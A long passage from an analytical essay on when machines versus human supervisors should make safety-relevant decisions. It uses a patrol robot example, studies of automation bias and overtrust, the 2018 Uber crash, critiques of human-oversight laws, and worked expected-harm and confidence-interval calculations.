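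*MIL-STD-882E* has a milder form of the same problem because it combines severity with likelihood in a matrix. A fatal accident rated "improbable", generally less than one in a million, receives the same "medium" risk level as a frequent but negligible injury. *HAIF* instead uses the consequences of error to limit which of its four tiers an AI can reach. If the consequences are high, even an AI with a long and good record on an easily checked task reaches only the second. A limit fits the presumption better than an average, since a good record on frequent, minor decisions is no evidence of being good at rare, dangerous ones.

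The hardest decisions to grade are those where the possible harm is severe and there is very little time. Severity favours leaving the decision to a person, but a person cannot decide in half a second. It helps to ask whether the severe harm would come from acting or from waiting. If a child runs in front of a car, waiting may kill the child, while braking unnecessarily will usually do much less damage, so the case for delegating emergency braking is strong. A robot armed with a stun gun may cause severe harm by firing. If there is no time for a person to decide, the robot should normally not fire unless somebody can show that holding back would be worse.

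Sometimes waiting and acting could both be fatal, as when a ship's gun has seconds to fire at something that may be a missile or an airliner. In such cases, somebody has to compare the two risks numerically before the ship sails.

Designers can often avoid the conflict. A slower robot that keeps its distance gives the guard more time. *MIL-STD-882E* ranks protective measures from most to least effective: removing the hazard, changing the design, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and using procedures and training. It advises against relying on procedures and training alone where an accident could be critical or catastrophic. Requiring a guard to approve each use of a stun gun is a procedure, whereas leaving the stun gun off the robot removes the hazard and the need to decide when to fire it.

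Conflicts between frequency and value judgement are easier to resolve. If a robot meets unknown people every night, a guard may not want to weigh privacy against security each time. The owner can settle part of the question in advance, for example by forbidding the robot to follow anyone into a toilet or a prayer room, and leave the rest to the guard.

### A security robot, graded

Suppose a company runs a thousand identical patrol robots in office buildings, each supervised by a guard in a control room, and is considering fitting them with a non-lethal device such as a stun gun. The grades below are judgements, and someone who knew a particular building might change several of them.

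| | Patrolling | Following a person | Blocking a door | Using a non-lethal device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | A broken bone, if someone trips over it | An injury, if a frightened person runs and falls | Death, if the person is escaping a fire | Death, from a fall or a heart problem |
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually the robot can back away | The robot can stop, but the fright remains | Only if the robot moves in time | No |
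| Time available | Under a second to avoid a collision | Usually ten seconds or more | A few seconds | A few seconds at most |
| How often it arises | All night | A few times a week | A few times a year | Perhaps never |
| Predictability | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Value judgement | Little | Privacy against security | Whether to detain this person | Whether force is necessary, and how much |
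| If the link fails | Continues slowly | Stops following | Moves aside | Device stays locked |
| If all robots share the error | Many minor collisions | The same kind of person followed in many buildings | Exits blocked in many buildings | Similar injuries in many buildings |
| **Who decides** | **The robot, within a set area and speed** | **The guard; the robot steers** | **The guard; the robot may move aside by itself** | **The guard, every time; without time to ask, no use** |

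The worst plausible harm from blocking a door is as bad as that from using a stun gun, because a person running for an exit may be a burglar or may have smelled smoke. The guard should therefore decide whether to block the door, but the robot should be free to unblock it as soon as it detects a fire alarm, smoke or a lost connection. Both decisions involve the same door and motors, but they should be treated differently because someone may die if the robot wrongly stays, while a burglar may get away if it wrongly moves aside.

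Following a person is the hardest decision to assign to either the guard or the robot. The harm is usually small, the robot can stop at any time, and the decision arises often enough to produce evidence. If a year of records showed that guards almost always approved the robot's proposals, and that the people it followed had rarely been harmed or wrongly singled out, the company could argue for letting it start following people by itself in certain areas. Until then, the guard decides. The guard should also decide whether to use the stun gun, because such a record is unlikely to accumulate and the remaining grades all favour human control.

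### What the approving person actually does

Three of the four columns require the guard's approval, but two companies could truthfully write "human approval required" in their policies and still give their guards very different roles. In one company's control room, the screen shows "Intruder: press to block exit", and the guard presses. Software has gathered and analysed the information and chosen the action, and the guard does only a small part of carrying it out. In the other control room, the guard sees live video, talks to the man through the robot's speaker, checks who is working late, and then chooses whether to block the door, follow him or leave him alone.

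A presentation by Smith (2012) describes the five categories of software control in the engineering standard *MIL-STD-882E*. The "semi-autonomous" category includes displays that require an operator to perform a predetermined action immediately, as well as software that operates dangerous equipment by itself but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. Software whose commands a person must complete falls into a less autonomous category only if there are independent safeguards and more than one source of the safety information.

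*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real case in an Israeli cheese factory where approval was a formality. When a sensor reported that one of 30 milk containers was empty, an operator had to press a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month a sensor failed, and pressing the button ruined a container of milk. The operator could climb a ladder and look inside, but that delayed production by 15 minutes and cost an average of 750 shekels, compared with 5,040 for wrongly flushing a container.

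The sensors were so reliable that checking was not worthwhile. Operators estimated that nine times out of ten they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. Even when an operator believed there was still milk inside, an alert was right 99.775% of the time. In that case, the expected cost was about 11 shekels in ruined milk for flushing and about 748 shekels in lost production for checking. The best policy was always to press the button, so the operator added nothing to the decision.

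The researchers described a case in which an operator followed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, and asked five people at the factory who was to blame. A control-room operator thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that operator fully responsible, and the financial and quality managers gave similar answers. Five people are too few to show how managers generally think, but the case shows how a moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it.

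The calculation uses a measure from Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, which builds on the four functions. For a system in which the machine advises and the person has the final word, the person's share of responsibility is

H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's choice, Y is the machine's output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The fraction is the share of uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once the machine's output is known. Suppose a robot recommends blocking the door in half of all encounters. A guard who always follows its advice has a share of zero. One who departs from it one time in a hundred, equally often in each direction, has a share of 8%, and one who departs from it one time in ten has 47%.

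Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified autonomous weapon whose operator could approve or abort each attack. If the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other things, a rational operator's share fell below 20%, and if it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. Whether the operator was in the loop or on the loop made no difference in the model, which ignores time pressure. Even with a machine three times as good, the operator's share rose to 40–50% when operator and machine differed greatly in how they weighed the possible errors or estimated how common targets were. A guard who thinks it much worse to detain an innocent person than to lose a burglar can therefore contribute meaningfully even if the robot recognises burglars better than she does.

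A high share does not prove that the person is exercising judgement, although a low one is a useful warning. A guard who tossed a coin would score 100%, because her choice could not be predicted from the robot's output. The weapon model also assumes that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and has a separate source of information, which operators in a control room often lack. Stanford Law School gives the example of a robot whose safety software uses the same camera as its main software. If a pallet blocks the view, both programs may make the same mistake. A guard who sees only that camera's picture has the same problem, and her approval adds little unless she can look from another angle or ask the man what he is doing there.

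## How well people supervise automated systems

A supervisor who approves a robot's actions makes them safer only if she notices when the robot is wrong. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the machine didn't warn her, and an error of commission when she follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite other evidence against it. Both are forms of automation bias. She can also overrule a machine that is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

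### Missed faults and bad advice

In *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, Skitka described an experiment that she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, reported their position at marked points on a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

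The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6 (no instruction to follow) |
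| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and only one student resisted all six. On average, the students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain their errors.

The aid still improved the total score, preventing about eleven mistakes on ordinary events and causing about six on the others. This is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally bad, but a net harm if the mistakes it causes do more than about 1.8 times as much harm as those it prevents. A guard working with a patrol robot, for example, could miss a blocked exit during a fire.

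In another experiment in the same report, pairs of students did no better than students working alone. The experiment compared 48 individuals with 48 pairs, in which the co-pilot did multiplication problems as well as watching the gauges. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Neither displaying "Verify" beside each instruction nor telling students that they must check made a difference. Students taught about both kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training (2.59 compared with 3.84), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

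Professional pilots have made errors similar to those of students in laboratory studies, who have little experience and little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs that would accompany a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

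### Why supervisors stop noticing

Watching for rare faults is hard because almost every check finds nothing wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency sets in when people handle several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affected both experts and beginners, and practice alone did not overcome it.

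Letting alarms direct attention is sensible up to a point. A guard watching six robots will look longest at the one with an alarm, and on most nights she will be right to, but she can miss a fault that sets off no alarm. Competition for attention can't be the whole explanation, though, because Skitka's students steered no better with the aid than without it, so any attention they saved on the gauges did not go into steering. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map also made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that people make less effort when they share a job with a machine, much as they do with other people.

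Attention also matters after a supervisor has decided to check. She may never look at the other evidence, look at it but give it too little weight, or look at it without taking it in. An order to verify every instruction addresses only the first of these failures, which may be why it had so little effect in Skitka's experiment.

A supervisor who has not been following events has to work out what is happening before she can act. Psychologists call knowing what is happening "situation awareness". A guard who looks up only when a robot's alarm sounds does not know which doors the robot has passed or whom it has met, as he would if he had been steering it. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. Its automatic throttle malfunctioned, and for several minutes the pilots did not check the engine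 instruments. When the autopilot then switched off, they had lost track of events and could not pull out of the dive. According to a NASA presentation on failures of automation, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and loss of situation awareness is a main reason for those problems.

People agree with a machine more readily if they see its decision before forming their own, according to research on anchoring cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). A guard who reads "intruder" before looking at the picture is likely to see an intruder. Time pressure strengthens the effect, because accepting an answer already on the screen is faster than working one out.

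The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several of these problems together in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator the parts they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. They also ask the operator to watch the automatic system, although people cannot pay attention for long to something that hardly ever changes. Operators lose skill at tasks they no longer perform, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens and the task is hardest. And if a computer makes a decision because it can process more information than a person, or process it faster, no person can check that decision as it happens. Improving a machine can therefore make its supervisor worse, because rarer failures give the supervisor less practice and make it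 harder to stay alert.

### Taking back control

Handover is the best-measured part of the problem, because driving simulators can record exactly when a driver touches the wheel or the brake. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, though the averages in individual studies ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or a vibration, and when they had practised a handover earlier in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road.

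At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 36 metres in 2.7 seconds. Even 2.7 seconds is an optimistic guide to safety, because it measures the time until the driver does something, and a driver may grab the wheel before she knows which way to turn it. In most of the experiments, the car also alerted the driver to take over. A car that misreads the road without detecting the error gives no such alert, and students using the aid in Skitka's experiment often missed the events it did not announce.

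That is roughly what happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reconstructed its last seconds:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The car detected Herzberg. The software classed her at various moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path properly.
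- **1.2 seconds before impact:** The software determined that a collision was likely. Uber had built in a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car did not brake during it.
- **0.2 seconds before impact:** The car sounded an alert and began to slow down.
- **Just before impact:** The driver took hold of the wheel. She braked only after the collision.

The driver had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and for doing too little about their complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It could review video of its drivers but rarely did. It had also turned off the manufacturer's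 emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. They did not charge Uber. Htin calls her a "liability sponge", another name for a person in a moral crumple zone. The description is only partly fair, because she could have watched the road and chose not to. She had more control than an operator who gets three seconds and a blurred picture. But Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why a person supervising an automated system might not be watching, and Uber's engineers still delayed braking for a second on the assumption that someone would be.

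### Knowledge and training

People differ in how readily they follow a machine, and an employer might hope to choose or train supervisors who rely on it only when they should. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied these differences in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random, and they could keep or change their first answer.

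Participants changed 23% of their answers. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a case of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who had done well in the practice rounds were less likely to change their answers in most conditions.

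The results show who defers to advice, but not necessarily who defers too much, because the main analysis counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. People who do little better than chance have good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

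Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, analysed responses to good and bad advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They estimated that in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. The cadets also changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when testing was described as still under way, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two.

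Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain this encouraging result, but other explanations are possible. The cadets were much better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a clear difference, but they could not adjust for everything that distinguishes people who choose an army career, or for the three years between the surveys. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, but that finding is compatible with training reducing it by half.

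Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the trials counted. They describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the paper's count of 1,592 is close to the total number of trials in which members of the public received any AI advice. Each of the 702 members of the public completed five easier rounds and received advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 trials in all. The 45% rejection rate therefore probably includes many people who kept an answer that the AI agreed with. Algorithm aversion does occur and can be fatal. In 1988, the crew of a US warship shot down an airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's system. However, this experiment provides little evidence of how common algorithm aversion is.

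Participants in both surveys gave their own answer before they saw any advice, which protects against anchoring. Skitka's students did not, and they followed wrong instructions 65% of the time. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap in results to this difference, but a guard whose robot announces "intruder" before she has looked is in the same position as Skitka's students.

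### When a person improves the result

Catching errors is only half of a supervisor's effect, because she can also turn right decisions into wrong ones. Suppose a machine is wrong in a share e of cases. The supervisor catches a share c of those errors and wrongly overrules a share f of the machine's correct decisions. The share of wrong decisions falls from e only if

ec > (1 − e)f

If a machine is wrong once in 100 cases and its supervisor catches half of its errors, she must overrule fewer than about one in 200 of its correct decisions to improve the results. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the limit is about one in 2,000. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are, but it shows why it is so difficult to improve on a good machine by supervising it.

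*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, tended to show gains.

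For supervision, the average matters less than whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed either alone, but when the AI did better, adding people made the results worse. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Apparently, only the people who were good at the task could tell when to trust the AI.

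Few of these experiments involved machines that move, and in most of them the AI gave advice on a single question rather than running something for hours. The comparison with the better of the two is also demanding, because an employer may not know beforehand which that will be. Still, the pattern suggests that a person is worth having where she makes the decision better than the machine, usually because she has information it lacks. A guard may know that the cleaning company changed its uniforms on Monday, or that the man in the storeroom has just argued with his manager. Some machines, including some software for finding tumours, are installed because they detect what people can't. Htin points out that asking a doctor to verify the output of such software means asking her to see something invisible to her.

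People who supervise a machine poorly can still have good judgement. In Skitka's experiment, students who worked without the aid noticed 97% of the events that students with the aid often missed. Both groups had the same gauges and training; the difference was that the students without the aid were doing the job themselves. This is an argument for keeping some decisions entirely with a person instead of giving them to a machine and asking a person to watch.

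### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses its own tools. Mitchell and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. It also asks for permission so often that the user develops "approval fatigue" and approves requests without paying close attention. Software agents are the most common kind of AI agent, but a similar system could plan the work of a fleet of robots, and its supervisor would face the same difficulties.

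Experienced programmers cope with supervising agents by taking two shortcuts, according to studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite. They treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts usually work, so they become habits. A guard could similarly approve a robot's plan to "escort visitor to exit" without checking which visitor or which exit. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers use people's responses to train later systems, so careless approvals may reinforce mistakes.

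The paper is an argument based on other people's research, and some of its evidence about agents comes from users' own reports. It has good evidence that supervisors lose skill and attention with older kinds of automation. Experiments are still needed to find out how quickly this happens with agents and whether better design could stop it.

Uneven abilities also make AI systems harder to supervise. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the leading general-purpose systems as "jagged" because they excelled at some hard tasks but failed at some that looked simpler, such as counting the objects in an image or reasoning about physical space. AI has improved a great deal since the report appeared in February, but the problem for supervisors does not depend on those particular weaknesses. People judge a colleague's reliability on easy tasks from how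 she handles hard ones. That inference fails with a jagged system, so the supervisor relaxes on simple-looking tasks that the system may get wrong.

Bengio and colleagues recommend several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails another can still prevent harm. Human approval is often one of these layers, but it is independent only to the extent that the person would have noticed the fault without the machine's help. In Skitka's experiment, participants had largely lost that independence within about an hour.

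### From screens to moving machines

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at screens, and physical surroundings can change their behaviour a good deal. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested people in a building with a real robot, which a researcher controlled from out of sight. The robot led each volunteer to a meeting room, in some cases going into the wrong room first and driving round in circles. While the volunteer sat reading, smoke filled the corridor outside and set off an alarm. The robot then pointed towards a door at the back of the building instead of the marked exit the volunteer had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half had just watched it perform badly.

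The full study in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) had 42 volunteers, most of them students. Some followed the robot even after hearing an experimenter announce that it had broken down. People began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some went where it pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Legal commentary has since exaggerated the result. Htin, for example, writes that every participant followed the robot towards a blocked exit.

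Following the robot was less foolish than it sounds, because the familiar way out was full of smoke and a device labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" might well lead to a better one. The volunteers were also not supervisors, since nobody had asked them to check the robot. By contrast, people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. If so, screen experiments could underestimate how far frightened people will follow a machine, but the comparison rests on a few studies that differed in other ways besides the presence of smoke.

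Faults are also far more common in laboratory experiments than in real work. Skitka's students met twelve in just over an hour. A guard might wait a year for the first serious one, so the experiments probably overstate how vigilant she would be. The experiments on aircraft identification paused while participants reconsidered, whereas a car keeps moving while its driver reconsiders, leaving less distance in which to stop.

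People supervising a machine on the spot have some advantages over participants in screen experiments. A driver can feel a car drift, and a factory worker can hear that a motor sounds wrong, without relying on the machine's sensors. A guard watching by video loses most of this evidence, so her position is close to that of the participants. Real consequences may also keep people alert in a way that course credits do not, although they did not do so in Tempe.

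Accidents are a poor way to estimate how often supervision works, because investigators don't write reports when a supervisor prevents one. The best evidence would be a count of faults in ordinary use, including those that supervisors caught. Without such a count, it is reasonable to take the direction of the laboratory results seriously but distrust their exact percentages.

### When supervision becomes an excuse

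Many laws respond to doubts about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. The EU's AI Act does so for systems it classes as high-risk, and it expects overseers to remain alert to automation bias. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm by making flawed systems acceptable without improving them. An agency can use software that is inaccurate or that many people object to, as long as an official has the final say. The official seldom corrects the software, for the reasons above, but the public believes that someone is checking it, and the official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

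Htin reaches a similar conclusion from negligence law. A regulator that requires supervisors to do a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty, because they will eventually miss something they were legally required to catch.

Whether a weak human check is better than none depends on what would happen without it. Someone who follows 65% of wrong instructions still rejects 35%, and a person can listen to a complaint or stop a machine in a situation its designers never imagined. If a company would run its robots anyway, adding a guard who catches a third of their errors is a gain, provided she does not overrule too many correct decisions. But if the regulator allows the robots to block doors only because a guard supervises them, people are exposed to the two thirds of errors she misses, and they would have been safer if the regulator had refused.

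Green would require an agency to justify using the software at all and to show evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works before it begins. This extends the presumption of human decision to cases where a person nominally still decides. A company that wants its robots to block doors "with human approval" would have to show how often its guards, working an ordinary night shift with their usual screens, notice a robot's mistakes.

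## Calculating when a machine should decide

Once a company knows how often its guards notice a robot's mistakes, it can compare the harm to expect if the robot decides with the harm to expect if the guards do. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed such a comparison for the job of detecting failures. It requires the rates at which the person and the machine each miss real failures and raise false alarms, the costs of both errors, and the frequency of failures. With a term added for delay, the expected harm from either decision-maker is

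expected harm = (dangerous cases × miss rate × harm per miss) + (harmless cases × false-alarm rate × harm per false alarm) + harm from delay

Under the presumption of human decision, whoever wants to delegate has to:

1. name the decision and the operating conditions, and estimate how many cases will be dangerous
2. measure the errors of the people who would really be supervising
3. measure the machine's errors in the same conditions
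4. put misses, false alarms and delay on one scale of harm
5. recalculate the machine's total with the highest error rate that its test results make plausible
6. delegate only if that total is still lower than the person's

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A robot carries heavy crates through a warehouse and should stop when somebody walking towards it is in danger. People approach it 10,000 times, and 10 of those approaches are dangerous. Either a person watching the robot or its own software decides when it should stop. A needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed danger as 500.

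| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers missed, out of 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Needless stops, out of 9,990 | 20 | 300 |
| Harm from misses | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harm from needless stops | 20 | 300 |
| **Total harm** | **1,020** | **800** |

The machine does less harm than the person, even though it makes 301 errors and the person makes 22, because the one miss it prevents is worse than the 280 extra stops it makes. Counting only correct decisions would therefore lead to the more harmful choice. The person would do less harm if the harm of a needless stop rose above about 1.79 (500 divided by 280), which could happen if crates fall off when the robot brakes. The break-even ratio of 280 stops to one injury is often more useful than the totals, because people who cannot agree whether an injury is 500 or 5,000 times as bad as a stop may still agree that it is more than 280 times as bad.

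The totals leave out delay. Whoever measures the guard's performance should count a stop that comes too late as a miss. Waiting can also be harmful in itself. If the robot had to pause for approval at every approach, and each pause did a fiftieth as much harm as a needless stop, the pauses would add 200 to the person's total.

### Allowing for uncertainty

The machine's miss rate of 10% is an estimate, and the true rate could be higher. Suppose the estimate comes from 100 staged approaches with dummies, of which the machine missed 10. Because the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to delegate, the test uses the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the experiment were repeated many times and the interval recalculated each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

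A good method for error rates is the Wilson interval, whose upper limit is

(x + z²/2 + z√n × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))) / (n + z²)

where x is the number of misses, n is the number of trials, p is x/n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows the result for 100 trials and for 300 trials with the same miss rate.

| Trials | Misses | Upper limit of miss rate | Machine's total harm | Person's total harm | Who decides |
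|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 17.4% | 1,172 | 1,020 | The person |
| 300 | 30 | 13.9% | 996 | 1,020 | The machine |

The machine is the same in both rows, but after 300 trials the company knows more about it. The machine's total stays below the person's as long as its miss rate is below 14.4%. At an observed rate of 10%, it takes about 245 trials to bring the upper limit down to 14.4%. Even after 300 trials the margin is thin, since the result would reverse if a needless stop counted as 1.09 instead of 1.

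Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that it is unreliable, especially for rare events. When the true rate is 0.5%, the 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% with 592. If a machine makes no errors in a test, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is certain to be zero. Brown and colleagues recommended the Wilson interval or a close alternative for samples of up to 40, and found little difference among the better methods for larger samples.

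The 95% level is a convention. A company that used a one-sided 95% limit rather than the upper end of a two-sided interval would need about 172 trials instead of 245. It should therefore fix the method and the number of trials before testing starts, so that it can't keep testing and recalculating until the machine happens to pass.

The example treats the person's figures as known, but in practice they rarely are. If the guard's 20% miss rate also came from 100 trials, its 95% interval would run from 13.3% to 28.9%, and her total would run from 687 to 1,464. At the lower end, her total would be better than the machine's central estimate of 800. A company that has never tested its guards can't tell whether a robot would be an improvement.

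### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If a machine's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported more than 30 operations without complications. A robot that has hurt nobody in 300 approaches may still hurt someone in one approach out of 100. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million approaches without an injury, and driverless cars need very long test mileages for the same reason.

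Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, objected to basing decisions on such limits. In their example, a dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye had caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, although nothing suggests that it is dangerous. They preferred to start from doctors' existing belief that the new dye was probably about as risky as the old one, and to update that belief with the 167 results. This gives an average risk of 0.022%.

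A cautious estimate of an error rate can also lead people to underestimate a danger. One researcher's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three, a cautious estimate of the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the researchers' best estimate. Similarly, overstating how often a robot raises false alarms could lead a guard to ignore a real alarm.

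The objection would change the result in the warehouse. If every miss rate is equally likely beforehand, 10 misses in 100 trials give an average rate of 10.8%, and the machine's expected total is 839. Winkler and colleagues' approach would therefore support delegating after 100 trials, when the cautious test still leaves the decision with the person. They are right that an upper limit is a poor estimate of harm, but the test uses it as a standard of proof. This is useful because the company that wants to delegate usually also chooses the starting beliefs. However, extra harm is done while testing continues, in this case about 181 units for every 10,000 approaches, and a less demanding limit is justified when that extra harm is high.

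Applying several limits at once makes the test stricter than it appears because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, combining rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism. In the warehouse, the number of needless stops is also uncertain. If that number came from 9,990 harmless approaches, its upper limit is about 335. Adding this to the cautious figure for misses after 300 trials gives 1,031, so the person would keep the decision. But both rates are unlikely to be that bad together. Treating the two errors as independent and combining their margins as the square root of the sum of their squares gives about 999, so the machine would decide.

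### Deciding case by case

So far a single decision-maker has handled every approach, but a machine could decide the easy cases and pass the rest to a person. C. K. Chow described the best rule for doing so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates the rule with a loss of 1 for an error and a loss of c for passing on a case. The machine should decide only when it assigns its answer a probability of more than 1 − c of being correct. If passing on a case is a tenth as bad as an error, that probability must be above 90%.

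When some errors are worse than others, Chow's rule compares expected harms. Suppose handing a decision to the warehouse guard counts as a harm of 0.3, which covers the guard's time and the slowing of the robot while it waits. If the machine estimates the chance of danger as p, the expected harm is 500p if the robot carries on and 1 − p if it stops. Both are above 0.3 when p is between 0.06% and 70%, so the robot asks the guard throughout that range.

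That can't be right, since a robot with an even chance of crushing someone should stop without asking. The mistake comes from giving every handover the same penalty, as though the guard's answers were always equally good. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the person's expected error in that kind of case, and called the method "learning to defer". It gave the example of software that is poor at detecting a type of skin cancer without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the software should decide despite its uncertainty. Designers can then add a separate penalty for the handover itself.

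The warehouse guard misses one danger in five, so asking her has an expected harm of about 0.3 + 100p. The robot should ask only when the chance of danger is between about 0.08% and 0.7%. It should carry on if the chance is lower and stop if it is higher. With the guard's errors included, the robot no longer asks her about nearly all the cases that Chow's rule would have sent to her.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) presented a training method that, given enough data, provably approaches the best rule for when a machine should hand a case to a person. When all errors are equally bad, that rule is to hand over a case if the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right. The method needs records of what people decided in similar cases. It also relies on the machine's probabilities, so a machine that assigns a high probability to a wrong answer in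 a case unlike its training data will not hand that case over.

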